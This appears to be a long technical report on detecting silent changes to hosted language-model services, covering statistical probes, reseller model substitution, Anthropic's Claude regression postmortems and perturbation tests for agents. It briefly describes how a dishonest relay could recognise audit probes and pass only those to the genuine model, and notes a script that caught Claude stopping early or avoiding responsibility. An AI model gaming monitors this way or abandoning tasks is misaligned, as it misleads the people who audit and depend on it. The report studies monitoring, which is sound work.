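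Without such a guarantee, a customer can send a probe. Suppose the online shop uses a hosted model to answer emails, and in December the answers get longer. Shoppers may be asking harder questions, or the provider may have changed the model. If the shop also sends the model the same question every hour, a lasting change in the answers to that question must come from the service or from the shop's own software that sends it.

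### Why identical requests get different answers

The comparison would be easy if a model always gave the same answer to the same request. But the server turns each token's logit, z, into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The server then usually draws the next token at random. The temperature T controls how random the draw is. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 1, the likelier one has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 99.995 per cent at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the server takes the token with the highest logit.

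A hosted model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the main cause is varying batch size, which changes the order of additions and so the rounding. A customer's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. The common explanation, that processor cores finish in a random order, is mostly wrong. In the paper's test, the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result every time. Successive requests can also reach different kinds of processor, which round differently.

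These rounding differences change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. In reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, small early differences can grow into different lines of reasoning and affect accuracy, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

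The methods below collect several answers from each period and compare them with a two-sample test, because raising an alarm at every changed answer would cause constant false alarms.

### Comparing sampled texts

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to whole answers. Its standard test uses 25 prompts that each ask the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from the service and ten more from a reference, either a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

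Suppose the reference model continues a prompt with "the cat sat" half the time and "the dog sat" the other half. Two random reference answers agree in 2.5 of the three positions on average. If the service now always writes "the cat sat", two of its answers agree in all three positions. One of its answers and a reference answer still agree in 2.5 positions on average. MMD² is 2.5 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so with enough answers the test would detect the loss of variety.

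Because this kernel compares one position at a time, it misses changes in which words appear together. If the reference answers are split equally between "yes, good" and "no, bad", and the new ones equally between "yes, bad" and "no, good", MMD² is zero. Some kernels can detect every difference, but they need far more answers.

At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the test detected a typical change 77.4 per cent of the time. The changes included storing weights at lower precision and adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently changes a model's answers on others, so a probe need not resemble the task the provider was trying to change.

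In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which comes from a different company. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.)

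A large distance did not always mean worse answers. On programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences. In several cases two versions gave very different answers that were nearly all wrong.

Later results were less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider reduced the precision of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, no better than chance. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software. A customer checking only whether the provider had swapped the model would consider this difference a false alarm, but a customer who needs stable answers might want to know about it.

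An auditor who has an open model's weights can run a stricter check. *DiFR* (2025) describes running the service and the trusted copy with the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws. This almost fully determines the correct answer, so the auditor doesn't have to compare distributions. The check doesn't work for closed models because customers can't see their weights.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

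A sampled token gives little information about the probabilities it was drawn from. Some services also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show small changes directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log-probabilities returned with it, usually five to 20 values.

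They repeat this N times in each of two periods. For every token i that appears in any list, they average its log-probability over the old responses, giving a_i, and over the new ones, giving b_i. If a token is missing from one response, they fill in the lowest value in that response's list, since the true value can't be higher. With n tokens in all, the statistic is the average gap:

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

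A permutation test on whole responses then gives the p-value.

Suppose three tokens appear, with old average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 and new averages of −0.58, −1.08 and −2.90. S is (0.08 + 0.12 + 0.10)/3 = 0.10. If the values normally vary by about 0.02 from one response to the next, ten responses from each period are more than enough to detect the change. The probability of the first token has fallen only from 61 to 56 per cent. An auditor who saw just the sampled tokens would need about 1,700 responses from each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall.

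To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered variants of a model. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were fine-tuned for between one and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had random noise added to the weights, or had a share of the weights set to zero, from one in 1,024 up to all of them. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling a variant from the original, using ten responses per prompt from each, and the yearly cost of sending the prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

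| Method | What it sends | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on a fixed test | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 passages to continue | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The low price also covers only one response an hour, so a window of ten takes ten hours to fill. Log-probability tracking was much more sensitive to small changes, though. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be removed.

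Every method performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network. In the smallest model, LoRA moved the weights between 250 and 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of steps. Longer probes hardly helped, and the longest, at 33 tokens, raised the AUROC by only about 0.01 over "x".

### 189 endpoints over four months

In 2025 the researchers sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten providers, and collected over 1.7 million responses. Each hour they calculated S between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They flagged a suspected change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The second condition prevents frequent alarms on endpoints whose values are always noisy.

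The rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. It found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms reflected real changes. The researchers asked some providers about earlier alarms. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service labels tokens.

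The field rule was also far less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule would have missed the change in the example, where S was 0.10. And because the reference moves, the rule could miss a gradual switch to a new model. The count of 37 therefore includes an unknown number of false alarms and omits an unknown number of small or gradual changes.

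### Inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method for endpoints that don't return log-probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. B3IT needs only the text of the answers. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

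Suppose the tokens "A" and "B" have equal logits, so the model chooses each half the time at any temperature above zero. A small update then raises A's logit by 0.02. At T = 1, the probability of A rises to 50.5 per cent, a change that would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At T = 0.01, it rises to 88 per cent, and at T = 0.001 the model almost always chooses A. If A's logit had started a full point above B's, the model would choose A every time at low temperature both before and after the update, so the update could not be detected from its answers.

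The paper's signal-to-noise result makes this precise. For a small change to the weights in direction h,

SNR² = (1/T²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h

Here J describes how each logit responds to the weights, so J h is how fast each logit moves. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of the sampled token, which captures how random the choice is. A higher SNR² means that the best possible test needs fewer answers. With only two plausible tokens, whose logits move at rates a and b and whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the formula reduces to

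SNR² = p(1 − p)(a − b)² / T²

With a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 while T² shrinks, so SNR² grows without limit. With a gap, p(1 − p) falls exponentially towards zero, faster than T², so SNR² also approaches zero. The table shows the values for a − b = 1.

| Temperature | Two tokens tied | Logits 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The result holds only if the update moves the two logits by different amounts, as almost any update does. Rounding to 16 bits makes some logits exactly equal, which should otherwise be extremely rare, and variation between batches can then put either token slightly ahead. Identical requests can therefore give different answers, which makes border inputs easy to find.

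B3IT sends many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, both appear in three tries 75 per cent of the time. B3IT then collects 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference. Later checks use three new answers to each of five prompts.

In the experiments, each prompt's score is the total variation distance between its old and new answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share. The five scores are then averaged. For an unchanged prompt with two equally likely answers, three identical new answers score 0.5 and a two-to-one split scores 0.17. Such a prompt gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five would do so in only about one in 1,000 checks. The simplest rule, raising an alarm if any token appeared in one set of answers but not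 the other, would not work with so few new answers, because at least one of five such prompts would trigger it in 76 per cent of checks.

On nine models in a version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only text, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

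The researchers then looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73 per cent of the endpoints when they tried 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76 per cent when they tried 2,000. The figure rose to 78 per cent when they included models that answer only after some paid reasoning. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see its first token. The sample left out expensive models, so these figures may differ for the leading ones.

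A separate trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It counted a change only if the average score stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints qualified. One alarm matched the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. This is stronger confirmation than in the log-probability study, but only one of the eight alarms was confirmed, and waiting four days is slow for a service in constant use.

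A border input that works on one model is hardly more likely than any other input to work on a different one, so the team usually has to search for new border inputs after a real change. The mix of answers at temperature zero also depends partly on batching, so a change in the server's traffic could conceivably break a tie between answers even without an update.

### Fixed prompts and resellers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by using the same prompts for every model. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into vectors and compares them with a baseline using a distance closely related to MMD. It accumulates evidence across checks, much as the betting methods do. In tests on a model the researchers ran themselves, the monitor detected switches to a different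 model, a new version, other serving software and 8-bit weights at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In December 2025 the monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra had set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's maker, Moonshot, had set off none. When an endpoint varies as much as DeepInfra's did, the monitor cannot tell an update from normal operation.

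When customers buy access through a reseller, or relay, the seller may also deliberately substitute a different model. In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. Their probes ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the shares of each choice form a fingerprint, which the auditor compares with one from the official service. Five probes with 50 requests each were enough for high detection rates across all 240 possible replacements of one model by another, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

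The test can also reject a relay that serves the right model. For some models, even a small change to the system prompt or sampling settings altered the choices enough to trigger an alarm. *KBF* (2026) points out that an endpoint's own past is a poor baseline because relays change their suppliers and settings so often. An auditor therefore needs a current sample from the official service.

### Changes that a probe misses

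A provider can block a probe or treat it differently from other requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made one-token probes impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API. A dishonest relay could recognise a fixed set of questions and forward only those to the genuine model. Varying the probes makes this harder, but it also makes the results harder to compare because the input is no longer constant. The law may also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

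Changes that affect only some requests are hard to detect. Suppose a model picks 7 in 60 per cent of its answers when asked for a random number, a cheaper substitute picks it in 20 per cent, and the relay sends a tenth of requests to the substitute. The share of sevens falls only to 56 per cent. With 50 requests, a test at the 5 per cent significance level would detect this fall less than 10 per cent of the time. If the relay sends only long or difficult requests to the substitute, short, easy probes never reach it, however many are sent.

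One-token methods also miss changes that begin later in the answer. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends them, and the first token would stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, since most updates alter the whole network. But a new safety filter that acts only on certain subjects would also leave the answer to "x" unchanged.

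A probe can also detect changes only on the route it takes to the model. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X in three incidents. A probe sent to the developer's API would not have included those prompts. Abraham and Bucknall's study covered seven developers that also run a chatbot, and none disclosed which model snapshot its chatbot used.

When a probe raises an alarm, the shop still doesn't know whether its email answers have got worse. A new processor, system prompt or model can produce the same alarm. To find out, the shop needs a second set of tests, with requests like its customers' and known good answers. It can afford to run these after an alarm, but perhaps not every hour. Chishti and colleagues propose grouping such tests by type of risk, such as broken formatting or unsafe content, and blocking any update that fails the required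 standard. With a hosted model the update is already live, so the shop can block it only if it can send its requests elsewhere, such as to an older snapshot or another provider.

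## Two episodes in which changes around Claude passed its maker's checks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, twice learned from users that Claude's work had got worse, even though it can inspect its own models and servers. It described the 2025 episode in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and the 2026 episode in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributed both to the software around the models, but outsiders can check only parts of its accounts.

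| Change | Live from | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Likely tokens dropped by a compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
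| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

### Requests on the wrong servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. A routing error began sending about 0.8 per cent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

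The harm was uneven. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and editing software with Claude, had at least one message misrouted. Others had no trouble, so the complaints contradicted one another.

Anthropic normally tests an update with benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try it, and releases it to a small group first. The benchmarks should have caught the routing error, but the company admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

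### How many test questions a small fall requires

Anthropic has not published how often misrouted requests failed. Assume, for illustration, that half of them failed when they would otherwise have succeeded. Accuracy then falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percentage points, for example from 80 to 79.6 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the formula reduces to roughly

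n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the accuracy and δ is the fall in accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent false alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.004, each version has to answer about 157,000 questions.

Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a test that ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. Suppose 100 answers flip, 60 from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and 60 or more would go from right to wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. The share of answers that flip replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. The table still assumes that half of misrouted requests newly fail.

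| Fall in accuracy | Matching case | Questions per version, separate sets | Same questions, 10% of answers flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 0.8% of requests misrouted | 157,000 | 49,000 |
| 3 points | A 3-point fall from any cause | 2,800 | 870 |
| 8 points | 16% of requests misrouted | 390 | 120 |

Kübler and colleagues combined six public benchmarks containing 25,282 questions. Using 20,282 of them, they detected a fall of only 0.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B after storing some intermediate results at lower precision. Only 4 per cent of answers flipped, and by the paper's formula the main test would detect a true fall of that size only about two-thirds of the time. Some answers flip even without such a change. When the researchers ran a smaller Llama model a second time, 1.3 per cent of its answers flipped.

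They also suggest saving money by removing questions that rarely flip, which almost halved the number of questions in one benchmark. That works for detecting a change that makes a model slightly less capable, since the borderline questions flip first. A routing error can spoil the answer to any question, including easy ones, so a provider looking for such errors should probably keep the easy questions.

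By 31 August a few hundred test questions would have been enough to detect the error, if they were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic later promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier tests did not cover them. A simpler check, which wouldn't have required judging any answers, would have been to count the short requests arriving at the servers meant for long ones. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that looked routine.

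### Stray characters

The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight, until Anthropic rolled the change back.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems before release partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a benchmark that marks only the final number in a mathematics answer gives full credit even if a Thai greeting appears halfway through the working. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

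### How the most probable token could disappear

The compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The cause was a mismatch in precision. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but part of the TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, XLA, is allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token worked from slightly different numbers.

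Between 0.25 and 0.5, BF16 values are about 0.002 apart. In a simplified example, "Paris" is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.2509.

1. One operation works in 32 bits and finds that the highest probability is 0.2509.
2. Another operation keeps only tokens whose probability reaches that maximum, but it reads the BF16 values, in which "Paris" has 0.2500.
3. No token reaches 0.2509, so "Paris" drops out.

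Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the mismatch, rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The company's account gives both 25 and 26 August as the release date. Removing the workaround exposed a different fault, in an operation called approximate top-k.

At higher temperatures, Claude chooses at random among the most probable tokens, typically those that together hold 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. Finding them means sorting a very long list that is spread across many chips. Approximate top-k finds the k most probable tokens without sorting everything. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, describe the standard method on TPUs:

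1. Divide the tokens into buckets of equal size.
2. Keep the most probable token in each bucket.
3. Sort the tokens that remain and return the first k.

Suppose eight tokens are split into four buckets, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05 in the first, 0.25 and 0.15 in the second, 0.08 and 0.03 in the third, and 0.03 and 0.01 in the fourth. The three most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. The method instead returns the tokens with 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08, because the token with 0.15 shares a bucket with the token with 0.25.

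Errors of this kind mostly affect less probable tokens. By default, the version in JAX, a Google programming library, is set to find 95 per cent of the true top k on average. For k = 50, the original formula for that target gives about 980 buckets. The 50th most probable token then shares a bucket with a more probable one about 5 per cent of the time, and the second most probable does so about 0.1 per cent of the time. The most probable token always ranks first in its bucket, so the method can't drop it unless the program is faulty.

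A fault in XLA sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong tokens for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The December workaround had accidentally hidden this. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Differential testing could have caught the fault, since the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, but only if the test had used an affected batch size and the same neighbouring operations. Even then, a check inserted into the code might have made the fault vanish. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. It then switched to an exact top-k, whose speed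 penalty turned out to be much smaller than it had once been.

The company's privacy rules made all three faults harder to diagnose. Engineers needed examples of bad answers to reproduce the faults, but the rules limit when they can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Users were also reporting three sets of symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

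### Three changes in Claude Code

In the second episode, Anthropic's API and model servers worked normally. The changes were in Claude Code and two related products, which control the model's input and settings.

One of these settings, called effort, controls how long the model reasons. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the work slightly less intelligent and the waits much shorter, and it announced the change in a message in the program. But it misjudged how much users would mind the drop in intelligence, and restored the higher default on 7 April. A trial with a small group of users could have measured their preference, which a benchmark can't do.

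The announcement didn't reach everyone. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change in an online discussion under the name bcherny, and one developer replied that the drop in quality had been their first sign of it and that they had lost about a day's work.

The next change, which Anthropic released on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers cache recent text, which makes the next request cheaper, and clear the cache after a period of inactivity. To make long-idle sessions cheaper to resume, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once if the user had been away for over an hour. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

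Suppose Claude decides in the morning to leave an odd-looking function alone because another program depends on it. When the developer returns from lunch, that reason is gone from the session, and Claude may well tidy up the function and break the other program. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive.

The change passed human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and everyday use by staff. To catch the bug, an end-to-end test had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue for several turns. Staff use should also have revealed it, but many employees ran a version built for trying out new features, and an unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding the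 cause took more than a week.

Each affected request missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported reaching their usage limits too fast. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions would probably have shown the fault without anyone having to judge the quality of Claude's code.

### The instruction to write less

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it also added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks without measuring any loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic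 removed the line on 20 April.

The pre-release evaluations should have caught this, but they were too narrow. Anthropic has written elsewhere that its first evaluations for Claude Code covered areas such as concision and file edits. An instruction to write less would, if anything, raise the score on an evaluation of concision.

A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation out of several is not strong evidence by itself. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published two months earlier, reports that changing only the computing resources available to an agent moved its score on a coding benchmark by six points. It recommends being sceptical of gaps of less than three points between models unless the test set-ups match. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran agents repeatedly on a benchmark of real software repairs and found that scores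 from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when nothing had changed.

They report a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs. If it is 1.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1, and a drop of three points or more occurs by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Averaging ten runs of each version cuts the standard deviation of the difference to 0.7, which makes such a drop very unlikely to occur by chance. Anthropic saw the same drop in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing the line had little downside.

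### An outside analysis of session logs

Users had been complaining for weeks by then, and some told Fortune (2026) that the company's first response had left them feeling "gaslit". The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who posted it on GitHub in early April, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis in the complaint from 6,852 session files, recorded on four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. The analysis is also available in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

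| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read (%) | 6.2 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude had evidently begun editing files without studying them first. The analysis also estimates that the typical block of reasoning had shrunk by 67 per cent by late February.

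The dates of these symptoms fit poorly with the three causes Anthropic named, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms and causes align closely. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The logs end six days after the caching bug appeared and 15 days before Anthropic added the instruction to write less. A change that Cherny mentioned in reply may better explain the February drop. When Opus 4.6 came out on 9 February, Claude Code began to let the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's later account does not list this change among the faults.

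The analysis has its own weaknesses. The edit counts inferred from its percentages are only about 1,200 for the good period and more than 14,000 for each of the later ones. In early March the user also went from running at most three sessions at once to running between five and ten or more, on more projects, so the work itself had changed. A script that features prominently in the analysis caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero means little. Cherny also objected that an update in March had only hidden the reasoning from view, and that a model reading the logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This objection doesn't affect the figures in the table, which don't depend on visible reasoning.

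The number of files read per edit is a promising signal for a provider because it can be calculated without correct answers or anyone reading conversations. Averaged over many users, it would depend much less on one person's change of projects. A drop in it can't establish harm, though, because a better model might need to read fewer files. In these logs the drop came about three weeks before 8 March, the date the analysis gives for the first report of worse quality. This only hints at a positive lead time, because the logs cover one user whose workload was changing.

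### What Anthropic changed

After the first episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, continuous evaluations on its live systems, and tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening their privacy. These remedies would probably have missed most of the faults in the second episode.

Tests of the live API would have given normal results in March, because the API was working. They could have detected the caching bug only by running through the public version of Claude Code in a session that had been idle for an hour. No evaluation could have settled the question of effort, because Anthropic had already measured the loss and accepted it. More sensitive evaluations might have caught the instruction to write less, as the broader set eventually did, but Anthropic had promised more sensitive ones mainly to find faults in its servers.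 Better tools for handling complaints could have helped with all three changes. Anthropic says users' specific, reproducible reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. Even so, the investigation lasted from early March to late April.

The second set of remedies is closer to the product. Anthropic said it would have more employees use the exact public version, run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to test the effect of individual lines. It also said it would put changes that might make Claude less capable through a longer trial period and release them gradually. Using the public version would not have been enough to expose the caching bug, because the display change suppressed it.

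Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so the company is giving the reviewer access to more code. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the changes contained a bug, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes.

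By October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90 per cent of Claude Code's code, and the team said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The caching bug arose where Claude Code's handling of past messages, the API and the model's reasoning met. If no engineer knows how all the parts fit together, finding such a bug before release depends even more on automated review and on tests that reproduce unusual conditions, such as a session resumed after a break.

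## Designing tests that inject a change on purpose

In a perturbation test, the team makes a change itself, so it knows the change's kind, size and time. A simple example is leaving a session idle for an hour and then resuming it. In live operation, nobody has a complete list of changes, so nobody can calculate what share a monitor missed. The TinyChange benchmark of altered models is a perturbation test, and Leest and colleagues ran another by injecting pipeline faults into old data. Agents are harder to test because their own actions affect what they see next and they often fail for reasons unrelated to the change.

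### The paired design

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built a simulated booking portal for a clinic. An agent has to combine information from mail, a calendar and the portal to book a suitable appointment. A page in the portal shows where each session takes place. After the agent has opened that page and gone on to the booking form, the software changes the session's location without announcing it. The agent can still go back and check, and the correct booking depends on the new location.

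Each feature of a good test prevents a different wrong conclusion about such a case.

| Feature | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The same task without the change | The move caused the failure, when the agent can't book appointments at all |
| Several runs of each version | The move caused the failure, when the agent's results simply vary |
| Only one change | The move caused the failure, when a new date format did |
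| Changes of several known sizes | The agent can handle any move, when the test only tried small ones |
| A change after the agent has read the old location | The agent noticed the move, when it only ever saw the new location |
| No announcement | The agent noticed the move, when it only followed a notice |
| A task that is still solvable | The agent missed the move, when no suitable session was left |
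| Harmless changes, such as moving an unrelated session | The agent knew which change mattered, when it reacts to all of them |

Kadu and colleagues check the test before running any agent on it. One script has to complete the task after the change, and a deliberately limited script has to fail it. During each run, they record separately whether the server sent a page and whether the page reached the model, since a lost page could look like carelessness by the agent. They also gave their grading system corrupted run records. It accepted none of the 26 records that people had designed from the rules alone, but it caught only 25 of 39 from an outside set. Simple log checks caught four of those 39.

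A test can help show whether a system missed a change or couldn't handle it by including a version of the task that reveals the new information. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, and in two of 16 when the page reminded it to check the source. When the page showed the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16. The model could evidently do the task, so it failed because it didn't check for the current location.

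*BlindToChange* (2026) makes a similar comparison using recent real-world events. It compares answers to a question that asks about a change directly with answers to one that depends on the change without mentioning it. Frontier agents almost always found the change when asked directly but often missed it otherwise, so a test that tells the agent what to look for will overestimate how well it keeps up with changes.

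When a change comes mid-session, the two versions should also share the same history up to that point. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives agents several groups of tools that solve the same task but differ in reliability. The session then splits into two branches, one in which a different group silently becomes the reliable one and one that continues unchanged.

### Chaos engineering

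Engineers were breaking working systems on purpose long before anyone did it to language-model agents. At the video service Netflix, a program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A monthly exercise simulates the loss of an entire region of data centres. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned these practices into a general method:

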